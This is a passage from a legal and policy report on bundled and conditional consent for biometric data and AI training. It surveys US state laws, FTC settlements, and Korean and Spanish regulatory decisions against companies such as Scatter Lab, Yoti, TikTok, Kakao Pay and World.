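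Rosenstengel rejected the encryption argument because Apple can lock, move or delete the data on its servers, which she considered enough to give it control of the data. Apple has a point that a company can't recognise anyone from data it can't read. But BIPA also regulates how long companies keep biometrics and when they destroy them, and Apple can decide both without the encryption key.

Apple won on the cropped pictures of faces, and the judge removed the class whose claims rested only on them. According to Rijo, a trial will have to settle whether a faceprint counts as a scan of face geometry, whether it can identify anyone, and whether Apple has control over faceprints that never leave a user's device. The Samsung ruling should help Apple on the last question. In that ruling, the Seventh Circuit declined to follow an earlier decision in this same Apple lawsuit, which had treated Apple's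 alleged control over its devices as enough.

Under these two cases, BIPA probably doesn't apply to the photo app's company if the app measures and groups faces entirely on the phone. If the app uploads the face templates, the company needs a written release, and encrypting the templates may not remove that requirement.

### States that reject "general or broad terms of use"

Most general state privacy laws define consent in terms similar to the GDPR's. The laws in California, Colorado, Connecticut and Texas also explicitly exclude acceptance of "general or broad terms of use", or of a similar document that describes data processing along with unrelated information. This exclusion is the closest American law comes to defining bundled consent, and it would invalidate the photo app's clause wherever the law requires consent. Virginia's definition has no such exclusion, but it requires agreement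 to be specific and informed.

The states differ more on when a company needs consent for sensitive data:

| Approach | States | What a company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | Colorado, Connecticut, Delaware, Indiana, Kentucky, Minnesota, Montana, Nebraska, New Hampshire, New Jersey, Oregon, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Texas, Virginia | Get consent before processing |
| Notice and opt-out | Iowa, Utah | Give notice and let people refuse |
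| Right to limit | California | Let people restrict use to what the service needs and a few other permitted purposes |
| Strict necessity | Maryland | Process the data only if strictly necessary for a product or service the person requested, and never sell them |

California has one of the strictest definitions of consent, but it rarely requires consent for the use of adults' sensitive data. A business can start using the data after giving notice, and people who want to limit that use have to find the link to do so. Maryland's law wouldn't let a business train AI on health details that the service doesn't need, even with properly obtained consent.

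Even an opt-in state may not require consent for face templates. Virginia's definition of biometric data excludes photographs and "data generated therefrom", which seems to exclude any template computed from an uploaded selfie. Connecticut has a similar exclusion, but it doesn't apply if the company generates the data to identify a specific individual. The photo app would therefore probably need consent to group faces in Connecticut but not in Virginia. These laws generally don't let individuals sue over missing consent, so people in either state would have to leave enforcement to the state's attorney general.

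### Health data in Washington and faces in Texas

Washington's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, is the US law closest to Chinese and Korean law. It covers information about a person's physical or mental health that hospital privacy law leaves out, including what a company infers from other data with machine learning. A company may collect such data only with consent for a specified purpose, or as needed to provide a product or service the person requested. Consent to share the data must be "separate and distinct" from consent to collect them. The company may sell the data only with a signed authorisation, which expires after a year.

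A chatbot company can therefore answer a question about an antidepressant without asking for consent, because the user requested the answer. It would need consent to train a model on the question, and accepting general terms wouldn't count as consent. The act also treats biometric data as health data. Its definition includes images of a face from which a template can be extracted, if the data identify someone, so it may cover a selfie even if no one has extracted a template. This definition is broader than BIPA's or the GDPR's. Individuals can sue under the state's consumer protection law, but they have to show injury to their business or property, which BIPA doesn't require.

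Since 2009, Texas has required companies to inform people and get their consent before capturing a biometric identifier, such as a voiceprint or a record of face geometry, for a commercial purpose. The law doesn't define consent or require it to be in writing. Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $25,000 per violation. In 2024 Meta agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion over face recognition in photos uploaded to Facebook, more than twice the Facebook settlement under Illinois's BIPA, although the Texas law had long looked weaker.

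From January 2026, Texas's biometric law no longer applies to identifiers used to develop or train an AI system, unless someone uses or deploys the system to identify a specific individual. A company could therefore train a portrait-restyling model on Texans' faces without the consent this law would otherwise require. A face-grouping model is less clearly exempt, because the app sorts pictures by person but may never link them to names.

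### What the Federal Trade Commission can do

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies on a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices because it has no privacy statute to enforce against most apps. A practice is deceptive if it misleads reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that people can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. Failing to get consent doesn't violate the ban by itself, so the FTC has to show that the company misled people or harmed them.

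The FTC's 2021 settlement with Everalbum is the closest precedent for the photo app. Everalbum's app, Ever, stored users' pictures and grouped them by face. The company told users that it wouldn't apply face recognition unless they turned it on. According to the FTC, this was true only in Illinois, Texas, Washington and the European Union, where the app showed users a prompt. Those places had specific laws that required companies to ask. Everywhere else, face recognition was on by default, and users couldn't turn it off until April 2019. Everalbum also used faces from users' pictures to develop recognition technology for business customers.

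The settlement required Everalbum to delete the templates of users who hadn't expressly consented and, more unusually, the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos. Before using people's biometrics for face recognition, it also had to disclose its purposes separately from any privacy policy or terms of use and obtain express consent. Losing a model may deter an AI company more than a moderate fine. But the order bound only Everalbum, which paid no fine.

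The FTC alleged that General Motors used a misleading process to sign drivers up for OnStar, its connected-car service, and for a feature called Smart Driver. Smart Driver collected precise locations and driving behaviour, which GM sold without drivers' consent. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Finalizes GM OnStar Order Over Geolocation Data Practices*, drivers often didn't understand that they had enrolled or that their data would go to others, including agencies that supply insurers. Under the order the FTC finalised in January 2026, GM can't give such data to consumer reporting agencies for five years. For 20 years, it must get affirmative express consent before collecting, using or sharing data from connected vehicles, with exceptions such as sending a location to emergency services.

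In March 2026, the FTC took action against OkCupid, a dating site. In 2014, the head of Clarifai, a company developing face recognition, had asked one of OkCupid's founders for large sets of photos. OkCupid's founders had invested in Clarifai. According to PPC Land's summary, the complaint alleges that OkCupid handed over nearly three million users' photos, with demographic and location data, without a contract, limits on use, notice to users or a way for them to opt out. When users later asked about it, the company denied releasing their information.

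The FTC's case rested on OkCupid's privacy policy, which promised not to share personal information except in listed situations or after giving people a chance to opt out. The proposed settlement prohibits OkCupid and its affiliate Match from misrepresenting their data practices, and imposes reporting duties but no fine. It doesn't require them to ask for separate consent before sharing photos, as long as they accurately describe what they do. Clarifai isn't a defendant, so the order can't make it delete a model as Everalbum had to.

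The lack of fines is due more to the FTC's limited powers than to leniency. The agency generally can't impose a civil penalty for a first violation of the ban on unfair or deceptive practices. It can do so only when a company breaks a specific rule or an existing order. In 2021, the Supreme Court also barred a method the agency had often used to recover consumers' money. Individuals can't sue under the FTC Act.

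A more basic limit is that the FTC's easiest cases are about broken promises, and a company that writes broad terms from the start has no promise to break. If OkCupid had plainly said in its policy that it might give photos to AI companies, the agency would have lost most of its deception case and would have had to prove substantial injury instead. The photo app's clause raises the same difficulty. It is vague, but it mentions faces and improving services, so the company could argue that it misled nobody. The FTC would have a better case if the company had first promised not to train on pictures and then quietly changed its terms. Knodel and colleagues note that the agency has already raised concerns about this practice.

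## How have regulators treated bundled consent in AI products?

The most detailed decisions on bundled consent in AI products concern Scatter Lab, a South Korean chatbot developer, and Yoti, a British age-check company. Regulators rejected the consent both companies relied on and found other violations, such as keeping data too long. Later Korean decisions against TikTok, Apple and Kakao Pay apply similar reasoning to data that aren't especially sensitive.

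### Scatter Lab and "new service development"

Scatter Lab ran two apps, Textat and Science of Love, that analysed people's relationships from their chats on KakaoTalk, South Korea's most popular messaging app. Between February 2020 and January 2021, the company also used these chats to build and run Iruda, a chatbot for Facebook users. It used about 9.4 billion sentences from some 600,000 users, according to *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'* (Jo, 2021).

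Scatter Lab trained Iruda's language model on the chats without deleting or encrypting the names, phone numbers and addresses in them. It also put about 100 million sentences written by women in their twenties into a response database. Iruda picked its replies from this database, so a user could receive a sentence that a real woman had typed to her boyfriend.

The privacy policies of both apps mentioned "new service development", and Scatter Lab treated people who logged in as having agreed to it. In April 2021, the PIPC decided that logging in did not amount to consent to a service like Iruda. Users could not have anticipated from that phrase that their private chats would be used in a chatbot. The PIPC added that this use restricted people's control over their information and could harm them in ways they couldn't predict. It concluded that Scatter Lab had used the chats beyond the purpose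 for which it collected them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea* describes the same finding as a lack of "explicit consent".

A more precise clause, such as "We will use your chats to train a chatbot that talks to strangers," would have told Scatter Lab's users what to expect, but people who only wanted to know whether their partner still liked them would still have had to accept it to use the app. The photo app's phrase "improve our services" is even less informative than Scatter Lab's wording, which at least indicated that the company might build something else.

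The PIPC also found that Textat and Science of Love had processed information about people's sex lives without separate consent. This finding was about the original apps, so Scatter Lab would have broken the law even if it had never built Iruda. It may be the more demanding part of the decision for other developers, because couples' chats predictably contain sexual details. In Korea, a contract doesn't remove the need for separate consent, so a company that analyses these chats only to give users the result they asked for may still have to get that consent first.

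The PIPC found eight violations. Scatter Lab had collected data from children under 14 without their guardians' consent, failed to destroy the data of people who had closed their accounts, and failed to delete or separately store the data of people inactive for over a year. It had also posted AI models on the code-sharing site GitHub, along with 1,431 sentences from the chats. The sentences contained 22 first names and 34 locations, some as precise as a neighbourhood, and showed whether the people talking were friends or lovers. Scatter Lab had pseudonymised the sentences, but the PIPC found that they still included information that could identify specific people.

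Scatter Lab had to pay 103.3 million won (about $90,000 at the time) for these violations, comprising a fine of 55.5 million won and a penalty of 47.8 million won. That is roughly 170 won, or 15 US cents, for each user whose chats it took. The PIPC also issued corrective orders. Jo calls this the first time Korea had sanctioned an AI company for indiscriminate use of personal data, and reports that even experts were divided over the case.

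### The damages judgment

Users also sued, and on 12 June 2025 the Seoul Eastern District Court ruled in their favour. According to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*, the court found that the company had failed to obtain clear and meaningful consent. Scatter Lab argued that it didn't need consent because it had pseudonymised the data sufficiently and training a model was scientific research, but the court rejected both arguments. The pseudonymisation argument was hard to defend because the PIPC had found that the company left names and phone numbers in the training data. The research argument matters beyond this case because many developers could describe training as research, even when they are building a product.

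The court awarded between 100,000 and 400,000 won (about $73 to $290) per person (Lee, 2025, *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*). Only people who sue can receive this money, but if all 600,000 users had been awarded the minimum, Scatter Lab would have owed 60 billion won, almost 600 times what the PIPC charged it. Scatter Lab has appealed. If the judgment survives, damages could deter companies far more than the original sanction did.

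### Yoti's face templates

Yoti's Digital ID app lets people prove their age or identity after they upload an identity document and take a selfie. In March 2026, Spain's AEPD fined the company €950,000 over the app. The fine included €500,000 for processing face templates unlawfully, €200,000 for invalid consent to research, and €250,000 for keeping data too long.

Yoti's app computes a template from the user's face and stores it while the account is active. When the user changes their PIN or recovers their account, the app scans their face again and compares the scan with the template. The AEPD rejected Yoti's argument that this was mere authentication and accused the company of "particular negligence". According to PPC Land, Yoti had repeatedly told users that it processed their facial pattern to guarantee their identification, while denying that this made the pattern special category data.

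The largest fine therefore seems to have been more for failing to request explicit consent than for bundling the request into the terms of service. Yoti didn't ask for explicit consent for the templates because it didn't think it needed it. A developer that misclassifies its data can design a whole product without anyone asking what the consent screen should say.

The AEPD treated the involvement of minors as an aggravating factor, since people under 18 are likely to use an age-verification product heavily. In Spain, Yoti's app relies on users to state whether they are 14 or over. The AEPD also counted it against Yoti that the company processed the data on servers outside the EU.

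### Yoti's research setting

The second fine concerned a setting much like the photo app's "Improve our models" switch. Yoti used people's data to train and improve its age-estimation algorithms unless they unticked a box in the settings. The data included facial images, month and year of birth, video and audio recordings, information about health and behaviour, and an estimate of skin tone that Yoti used to check its models for bias. Yoti collected such data from users as young as 13.

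Yoti replied that it had made the setting clear and that people could opt out. The AEPD answered that a company must obtain valid consent before it starts processing data, so a later chance to revoke consent is not enough. After the Planet49 judgment on pre-ticked boxes, Yoti had little basis for arguing otherwise. Biometric Update considers this the easiest of the AEPD's complaints to fix, because it requires only small changes to the design and default settings. The interface would be easy to change, but Yoti would presumably have fewer face images for training afterwards.

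### How long Yoti kept the data

Yoti kept the face templates for as long as the account was active, or for three years after the user's last activity. The AEPD considered this disproportionate because the check that the selfie shows a live person is over once the account exists, and many users may never change their PIN or need to recover their account. It also objected to Yoti keeping users' locations, derived from their IP addresses, for five years, when Yoti needed them only to work out which country's age rules applied. Another objection was that Yoti kept images of fraudulent documents for up to two years to train its fraud-detection software.

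Biometric Update points out that the AEPD never explained how account recovery could work if Yoti had no stored template to compare with the new scan. This is a good objection to the finding on templates, though not to the findings on locations or fraudulent documents. Nobody knows who will lose their phone, so a company that offers recovery by face has to keep a template for everyone who might use it. Yoti could perhaps keep templates only for people who choose this recovery method, but then it would have to offer another method.

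### Yoti leaves the Spanish app stores

Yoti rejected the decision "in the strongest possible terms" and appealed to Spain's National Court, the Audiencia Nacional. It said it had cooperated with the AEPD's requests for information but was never notified that it was under investigation. *Digital wallet Yoti sees Spanish GDPR fine temporarily suspended* (Lauwereys and Brandstätter, April 2026) reported that Yoti didn't have to pay the fine while the court considered the appeal. Yoti's chief executive said that, for now, the company also didn't have to consider halting its services in Spain.

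Five months later, on 3 September, Yoti nevertheless gave a week's notice that it would remove the app from Spanish app stores, as MLex's *Yoti pulls Spanish ID app after €950,000 fine over processing biometric data* (2026) confirms. Existing users can keep using the app but won't receive updates. Yoti hopes to bring it back after the appeal.

In the statement quoted in PPC Land's *Yoti halts its Digital ID app in Spain on September 10* (2026), Yoti accepts that a stored template is special category data and that people must consent to it freely. But it says complying with the AEPD's decision would mean offering a way to use the app without a face scan, which it refuses to do. The app requires a scan to add an identity document, recover an account, change a PIN or delete an account. Yoti argues that a PIN, a password or a code sent by text or email would be less secure, because people can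 give those to someone else.

PPC Land notes that Yoti's list of alternatives leaves out passkeys, cryptographic keys held on the user's device. People often unlock a passkey with their face or fingerprint, but they can use the phone's screen lock instead, so passkeys would give them a choice. A passkey tied to one device is less useful for recovering an account after that device is lost, which is when Yoti's argument for a face scan is strongest. The argument is weakest for deleting an account, because a user who wants Yoti to stop processing their face has to scan it once more. Yoti says its privacy design prevents it from deleting Spanish accounts on users' behalf.

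The AEPD's decision is a national one that binds only Yoti, and it is under appeal. The Age Verification Providers Association, the trade body that objected to it, therefore overstates its effect when it warns that the decision affects every digital identity provider under the GDPR and threatens the EU Digital Identity Wallet, an official identity app that each member state must offer by the end of 2026. But other providers in Spain have reason to worry, because the AEPD had already rejected a similar argument in February 2026, when it warned the company behind World's iris scans.

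### Consent that didn't save the processing

Companies in Spain can be fined over their use of biometrics even if they asked people for consent. Aena, which runs Spain's airports, let passengers board by face recognition and stored their facial templates in a central database. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, fined it about $11 million in 2025. In a statement, Aena (2025) said that passengers had voluntarily given informed consent and that no data had leaked. It also disputed the AEPD's finding that its data-protection impact assessments were inadequate.

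The AEPD considered that Aena could have sped up boarding in a less intrusive way, and that the harm from a breach of the central database would outweigh the benefits. According to Biometric Update's *Spanish airport operator Aena fined 11M over biometric boarding program*, Aena also failed to tell passengers clearly how long it kept their data and how they could withdraw consent. Clearer information might have fixed the problems with consent, but it would not have removed the risk created by the central database.

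A Spanish gym chain that made face recognition the only way to enter received a much smaller penalty. El Cronista's *Multan con más de 90.000 euros a una cadena de gimnasios* reports three fines totalling €160,000, including one for processing biometric data without express consent. The AEPD reduced the total to €96,000 because the chain admitted responsibility and paid voluntarily.

### TikTok and Siri in Korea

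The PIPC's July 2026 decision against TikTok is the closest match to bundling in the strict sense, though it did not depend on whether the data was sensitive. TikTok supplies website and app owners with tools, such as TikTok Pixel, that record what visitors click, buy, search for and view. About 71,000 companies in South Korea used these tools. TikTok linked the records of some 9.45 million Korean users to their accounts and devices, then used the records to target advertising.

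The PIPC found that TikTok hadn't clearly told people about this tracking and had combined consent to it with the consent required to use TikTok, so people had no meaningful way to refuse. According to Financial News' *Targeted Ads Hidden Behind “Mandatory Consent”* (2026), the PIPC explained that consent is invalid without a meaningful choice, even if the company formally obtained it. The photo app's single button has the same fault, and it covers face templates as well.

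The PIPC sanctioned Apple on the same day over Siri, its voice assistant. After October 2019, Apple asked for separate consent to use people's voice recordings to improve Siri. But it also converted recordings into text and kept using the transcripts for the same purpose without a separate legal basis. Apple introduced an opt-in for transcripts during the investigation.

Apple had a separate consent request in this part of the decision, but it covered too little. Someone who refuses to share a recording is unlikely to expect the company to keep using a transcript of it. A chatbot developer could make the same mistake if it asked for consent only to use the original chats but also used summaries or embeddings (numerical representations of text) made from them.

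The fines totaled 10.558 billion won. Apple's was 252 million won, leaving about 10.3 billion won (roughly $7 million) for TikTok. The fines covered defective consent and both companies' failure to explain properly how they sent data to affiliates abroad.

### Kakao Pay and the scoring model

The Kakao Pay case also didn't depend on whether the data was sensitive, but it shows what can happen to a model built with data its developer shouldn't have had. Kakao Pay is a Korean payment app accepted in Apple's App Store. Apple had Alipay, another payment company, score each customer on whether they would have enough money to cover their purchases.

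To help Alipay build the scoring model, Kakao Pay sent it data about 16 million users on three occasions between April and July 2018. The PIPC (2025) lists 24 types of information, including scrambled versions of phone numbers and email addresses, account balances, and the number of payments and transfers over the previous seven days. From June 2019 to May 2024, Kakao Pay sent data every day, eventually covering about 40 million people. Many of them had Android phones, so they didn't need an App Store score.

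In January 2025, the PIPC fined Kakao Pay 5.97 billion won ($4.16 million) for sending the data abroad without proper consent. It also fined Apple for not telling users that Alipay was processing their data. The PIPC did not fine Alipay but ordered it to destroy the scoring model, an order that resembles the FTC's settlement with Everalbum. Such an order could cost a developer more than a fine if it has spent months training the model.

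Kakao Pay sued to overturn the sanctions and lost in the Seoul Administrative Court on 11 June 2026. *Customer Data Leaked from Alipay* (Sung, 2026) reports that users had consented to the use of their data to identify and authenticate them and to settle bills. The court held that this was not specific and clear consent to sending the data to Alipay or calculating scores. It also gave weight to the transfer of data about people who didn't use Apple's services, which was hard to connect to any payment they had made.

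According to the PIPC, if the photo app's company uses a model provider abroad, its obligations depend on the provider's role. If the provider merely processes data on the company's behalf, the company has to disclose the transfer in its privacy policy. If the provider takes on its own responsibility for the data, the company needs a legal basis such as consent. A provider that only restyles portraits would probably count as processing on the company's behalf, but one that may also train its own models on them probably would not.

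### What regulators punished, and what it cost

| Case | What was wrong with the consent | Fine | Other consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scatter Lab, 2021 | Purpose too vague; no separate consent for data on sex life | 103.3 million won, or about 170 won per user | Corrective orders; damages, under appeal |
| Kakao Pay and Alipay, 2025 | General consent didn't cover the transfer or the scoring | 5.97 billion won for Kakao Pay, or about 150 won per user | Alipay must destroy the model |
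| Yoti, 2026 | No valid exception for templates; research use on by default | €950,000, or 6.3% of annual revenue; suspended | Orders to comply, under appeal; Yoti left Spain's app stores |
| TikTok, 2026 | Ad tracking bundled with mandatory consent | About 10.3 billion won, or about 1,100 won per user | Corrective orders |
| Apple (Siri), 2026 | Separate consent for recordings but not transcripts | 252 million won | Apple added an opt-in |

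Only the TikTok decision relied mainly on the lack of a separate choice. Scatter Lab and Kakao Pay lost because people couldn't tell from what they had agreed to how the companies would use their data. A separate screen and button for "new service development" would not have solved that. A developer that splits its consent screen but keeps the vague wording has probably fixed the less important problem.

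The fines have little to do with the number of people affected, and they can hurt small companies much more. Yoti's revenue was about €15 million. The GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, so the AEPD could fine a company of that size more than 4% of its revenue. Apple, with annual revenue of over $400 billion, earns the amount of its Siri fine in less than a minute. For a company like that, an order to change the product or delete a model is a more credible threat.

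No company in these cases has yet persuaded a regulator or court that broad terms or a default setting amounted to valid consent. Yoti came closest when its fine was suspended, but a suspension doesn't decide who is right. Companies have done better with arguments about issues other than consent. Samsung won in the United States because it didn't control the face templates on people's phones, and the UK regulator accepted that age estimation can fall outside the rules on biometrics.

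This record may make bundled consent look riskier than it is. Regulators announce the fines they impose, but they have less reason to publicise complaints they don't pursue or investigations they drop. Scatter Lab had been using people's chats to develop and then run Iruda for almost a year before the PIPC began to investigate, and Kakao Pay sent data to Alipay every day for nearly five years.

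## Can a product require consent or pay for it?

Consent has to be freely given as well as separate. It may not be freely given if a company makes a service conditional on it, pays people to agree, or charges those who refuse. TikTok's Korean users, for example, had no meaningful way to refuse ad tracking, and a separate checkbox wouldn't have helped them if they had to tick it to open the app.

### The rules on conditional consent

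Under Article 7(4) of the GDPR, anyone assessing whether consent is freely given must take "utmost account" of whether a company makes a contract or service conditional on consent to data processing that the contract doesn't need. Under Recital 42, consent isn't freely given if people can't refuse or withdraw it without detriment. Under Recital 43, consent is presumed not to be freely given if a company requires it for a service but doesn't need it to provide that service.

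The European Data Protection Board sees very little room for exceptions, although "utmost account" stops short of a ban. It also rejects the argument that consent is freely given because users who dislike the condition can go to a competitor. Their freedom would then depend on what other companies offered, and a company relying on this argument would have to monitor the market to know whether its users' consent was still valid.

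Article 16 of China's PIPL prohibits a company from refusing to provide a product or service because someone withholds or withdraws consent, unless the processing is necessary to provide it. The refusal itself is a violation, whereas under the GDPR forced consent is invalid and the company loses its legal basis for the processing. A user in China who was locked out therefore has grounds for a complaint even if the company never processed their data.

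Under both laws, the answer depends on what is necessary. A practical test is whether the feature still works without the data. Without face templates, the photo app can still turn a selfie into an oil painting, but it can't group pictures by face. It also doesn't need to keep the selfie for training to make the painting. The company may have needed people's pictures as a whole to build the restyling model, but keeping this user's selfie doesn't change their painting.

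The test's weakness is that its answer depends on how one describes the feature. For example, face data is necessary if the feature is described as "signing in by face", but not if it is described as "signing in to an account". A company that wants to require the data will prefer the narrower description, so it is fairer to base the description on what the user is trying to do.

### When the sensitive data are the feature

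A banking app can refuse face login to anyone who won't let it compute a template of their face. This doesn't put the customer at a legally relevant disadvantage, because they can still reach the same account with a password. Closing their account for refusing consent would.

Some products can't work for a person who refuses consent. An app that only tells parents which of them their baby resembles, for example, has to measure faces. Its developer can require consent, but in the EU must still ask for it explicitly. Even if the only alternative is to delete the app, people learn from the request that the app will measure their faces, and they can later withdraw their consent.

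Someone who agreed to face login can later withdraw consent, and the company then has to let them into their account some other way. The company therefore needs a fallback even if every new user agrees to face login. Yoti has no such fallback and requires a face scan even to delete an account.

### When another method would do

The Valencian International University made students who took exams from home accept face recognition and two cameras. The software checked throughout the exam that the person in front of the screen was the enrolled student. Spain's data protection regulator, the AEPD, fined the university €300,000 for processing biometric data without a valid exception and €350,000 because less invasive methods existed, according to its *Memoria anual 2025*. The regulator's reasoning on consent is quoted in *Data Protection Authority fines university €750,000 for its use of biometric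 data* (2026) by ANECA, Spain's agency for university quality, though the headline overstates the total by €100,000. The regulator found the consent invalid because students had "no real and effective alternative" to the software if they wanted to take the exam online.

Chambers and Partners' *Data Protection & Privacy 2025* (2025) reports that the AEPD had accepted face recognition for online exams if students could choose to sit them in person, but changed its criteria for biometrics in November 2023. Its new guide covered the use of biometrics for access control. Biometric Update's *More than consent needed for legal biometric data use* summarises the guide as saying that consent alone doesn't make this processing lawful, and that the organisation also has to show that its purpose justifies the risk.

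In the university's case, the AEPD said a specific law would have to name the prevention of exam fraud as an essential public interest and set out the safeguards. The larger fine was also unrelated to consent. So the option of an exam hall might have made the students' consent freely given without making the software lawful. Similarly, Aena's boarding system was voluntary, but the AEPD still fined Aena, solely for lacking a proper impact assessment.

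An alternative also has to be reasonable. In its guidelines on video devices, the European Data Protection Board says a company using biometrics for authentication must offer another method without restraints or additional cost. An exam hall 500 kilometres away would be unlikely to qualify for someone who chose a distance-learning university because they couldn't travel.

Gyms have less reason than universities to require biometrics, because a receptionist can check a membership card. The AEPD fined the Spanish chain Supera for making face recognition the only way in. According to El Cronista, Supera had wrongly assumed that a facial pattern wasn't personal data, and had failed to assess the risks or properly inform members. Facua, a consumer association that had complained about the chain, argued that members could not have consented freely because they had no alternative. Another gym operator,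 River Mados, paid a total of €6,000 over a fingerprint system.

The AEPD closed a case against a third chain, Macro Fit, although it too required fingerprints. The AEPD's *Resolución de archivo de actuaciones* describes how Macro Fit stored the fingerprint template only on a card, wristband or key ring that the member carried. A reader at the turnstile compared the member's finger with that one template. The chain said it kept no copy, and pointed out that the AEPD had recommended this design to another gym. Macro Fit had received only two complaints from an estimated 120,000 customers in ten years. It had arranged to replace the fingerprints with QR codes before the AEPD closed the case.

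An alternative also does little good if people aren't told about it. In June 2023, the Catalan town of Albatàrrec announced that its swimming pools had a face-recognition entrance, so everyone buying a season pass had to register at the town hall. A resident complained to the Catalan data-protection authority, the Autoritat Catalana de Protecció de Dades. The town replied that people could have a printed pass instead. The resident said nobody had mentioned this, and that a clerk had added a cross next to "Yes" on a form where the resident had ticked a more limited option.

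The authority closed the case because it had no proof that the town refused passes to people who declined. The resident had asked to stay anonymous, so the authority couldn't ask the town to respond to their account. The town's announcement, however, mentioned no printed pass. Applying the presumption of innocence here is defensible, but it fits poorly with the CJEU's rule that the controller has to prove consent.

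### When a company pays for the scan

World, formerly Worldcoin, offers people a digital proof that they are human. They look into the Orb, a spherical scanner that photographs their eyes and face and turns the iris pattern into a code. The system compares the code with earlier ones to stop anyone from registering twice. World's developer, Tools for Humanity, has given people cryptocurrency tokens for being scanned.

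The AEPD stopped the scans in Spain in March 2024 for reasons other than the tokens. Its *Acuerdo de adopción de medida provisional* lists complaints that the company scanned minors, didn't make clear that it was collecting biometric data, and told people who wanted to withdraw consent to delete the app. One person said that the online deletion form required an emailed code, which always arrived after it had expired. The AEPD provisionally concluded that the consent was not informed, and that it was not free because people had no way to withdraw it. The company also hadn't shown that it needed biometrics.

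The order could last only three months, because Bavaria's authority leads the EU case. Worldcoin sued the AEPD but later made a binding promise to stay out of Spain until the end of the year or the Bavarian decision (UODO, *Worldcoin zobowiązuje się do zaprzestania działalności w Hiszpanii*, 2025). Biometric Update's *Worldcoin calls truce with AEPD ahead of GDPR compliance decision* named deletion rights and the payments as possible obstacles in Bavaria.

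Deletion turned out to be the main issue. In December 2024, the Bavarian authority ordered the company behind World to introduce a deletion procedure that complied with the GDPR, to get explicit consent for certain processing steps, and to delete some data it had collected without a sufficient legal basis. The company appealed. Deletion is awkward for World because a person whose code has been deleted could register again.

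South Korea's PIPC fined the Worldcoin Foundation and Tools for Humanity about 1.1 billion won in September 2024. It found that they had not obtained separate consent for iris codes or properly told people why they collected the codes and how long they would keep them. It also found that they had sent the data abroad without the required notice. A clearer Korean consent screen could have fixed most of these problems, and they could still have offered tokens.

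Authorities elsewhere objected to the payment itself. Kenya's government suspended the project in August 2023, after people queued for tokens worth about $50. In May 2025, the Kenyan High Court held that the company had obtained consent by inducement and had not carried out an adequate impact assessment. It ordered the company to delete the data. In January 2025, Brazil's data-protection authority, the ANPD, prohibited the company from offering cryptocurrency or any other compensation for iris scans. It reasoned that payment could interfere with people's free choice, especially if they were vulnerable.

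One can object that an offer of money gives people an extra option instead of taking one away, as locking them out does. Adults accept payment for medical trials that carry greater risks than an iris scan. The European Data Protection Board doesn't rule out every incentive either, although the company has to show that consent was still free. However, people can't get a new iris if something goes wrong, and $50 is most persuasive to those who need the money most. It also attracts people who have no interest in a proof of humanity and little reason to read about one.

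The Spanish and Bavarian concern about withdrawal seems better founded, because it doesn't require anyone to decide how poor a person must be before $50 overrides their judgment. The payment is much less troubling if someone can take the money, change their mind next week and have the code deleted. Consent that can't be withdrawn in this way is defective even when no one is paid for it.

Tools for Humanity tried to return to Spain in January 2026, when it told the AEPD that it would open a location in Barcelona and replace the tokens with benefits such as digital subscriptions. This change might make the reward look less like a purchase, but the benefits would still count as compensation under the Brazilian order. The company also said that users now kept their own biometric data, and that a new technique anonymised the data once it left the Orb.

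On 13 February, the AEPD issued a formal warning. PPC Land's *Spain's data regulator warns World's iris scan operator over GDPR risks* (2026) notes that the warning is not a finding that the company broke the law. The AEPD's *Advertencia* (2026) does not rule on the rewards. It disputes the company's claim that the scans fall outside Article 9, because a code that shows whether someone has registered before appears to identify them uniquely. The AEPD also doubted that users fully controlled data they could reach only through the company's app. It told the company to consider a non-biometric alternative in its impact assessment and to make sure that its age checks and any explicit consent met the GDPR's requirements. The company postponed the relaunch, according to MLex's *'Tools for Humanity' Spanish relaunch postponed due to privacy concerns, DPA says* (2026).

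### When refusing costs money

In November 2023, Meta gave European users of Facebook and Instagram a choice between accepting personalised advertising and paying a monthly subscription for a service without ads. This model is known as "consent or pay". Meta could point to the CJEU's remark about charging "an appropriate fee" to people who refuse consent.

The European Data Protection Board read that remark narrowly in its Opinion 08/2024, adopted in April 2024. It concluded that large online platforms will in most cases not obtain valid consent if users' only choices are to accept behavioural advertising or pay. It said platforms should consider offering a free third option that uses little or no personal data for advertising, such as one with ads based on the page a person is viewing. The Board is concerned that a fee turns data protection into something people have to buy.

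Meta has since added a free option with "less personalised" ads, but the dispute over how it presents this option continues. The European Commission found in April 2025 that the original choice had breached the Digital Markets Act, an EU law for the largest platforms that relies on the GDPR's definition of consent. Meta changed its screens again in January 2026. BEUC, the federation of European consumer organisations, accepts in *Users still stuck in the mud* (2026) that the screens have improved. For example, Meta has removed one that told people they were "all set" before they reached the less personalised option.

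BEUC's remaining objections vary in strength. Users still have to choose between paying and seeing ads first, and they see the less personalised option only if they choose ads. For those who had personalised ads under the old design, personalised ads will probably already be selected. People who pick less personalised ads also have to sit through ad breaks. BEUC points out that Meta doesn't need to interrupt people because it has less data, so the breaks look like a penalty for refusing.

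It is less convincing when it criticises Meta for telling people that their ads will be less related to their interests if they refuse. That is true, and Korean law would require a company to mention such a disadvantage. The better complaint is that Meta explains this disadvantage but says little about the tracking people accept when they agree.

A chatbot company might take the same consent-or-pay approach by training on free users' chats and charging those who don't want this. The Board's opinion covers large platforms and behavioural advertising, so it wouldn't settle whether the company could do this. But if the company relied on consent, a user who couldn't afford the subscription would have to let it train on their questions about their antidepressant or go without the chatbot. A free version with training switched off would avoid the problem, and the company could still charge for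 a better model or higher usage limits.

### Do optional biometrics weaken security?

Companies that check identities say that letting users choose freely whether to take a biometric check would defeat the purpose of their product. In *Biometrics, Digital Identity and GDPR* (2026), the Age Verification Providers Association (AVPA) extends its argument about younger siblings to passkeys, which Apple and Google now let people share. It argues that if the biometric check is optional, people who want to lend their identity will choose the PIN.

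The last point is a good one, and it also applies to exam fraud. Biometric Update's *AEPD makes case for alternatives to EUDI Wallet, biometric authentication* adds, citing the US standards institute NIST, that no other method ties a person to a digital identity as well as biometrics. In-person checks come closest but are slower.

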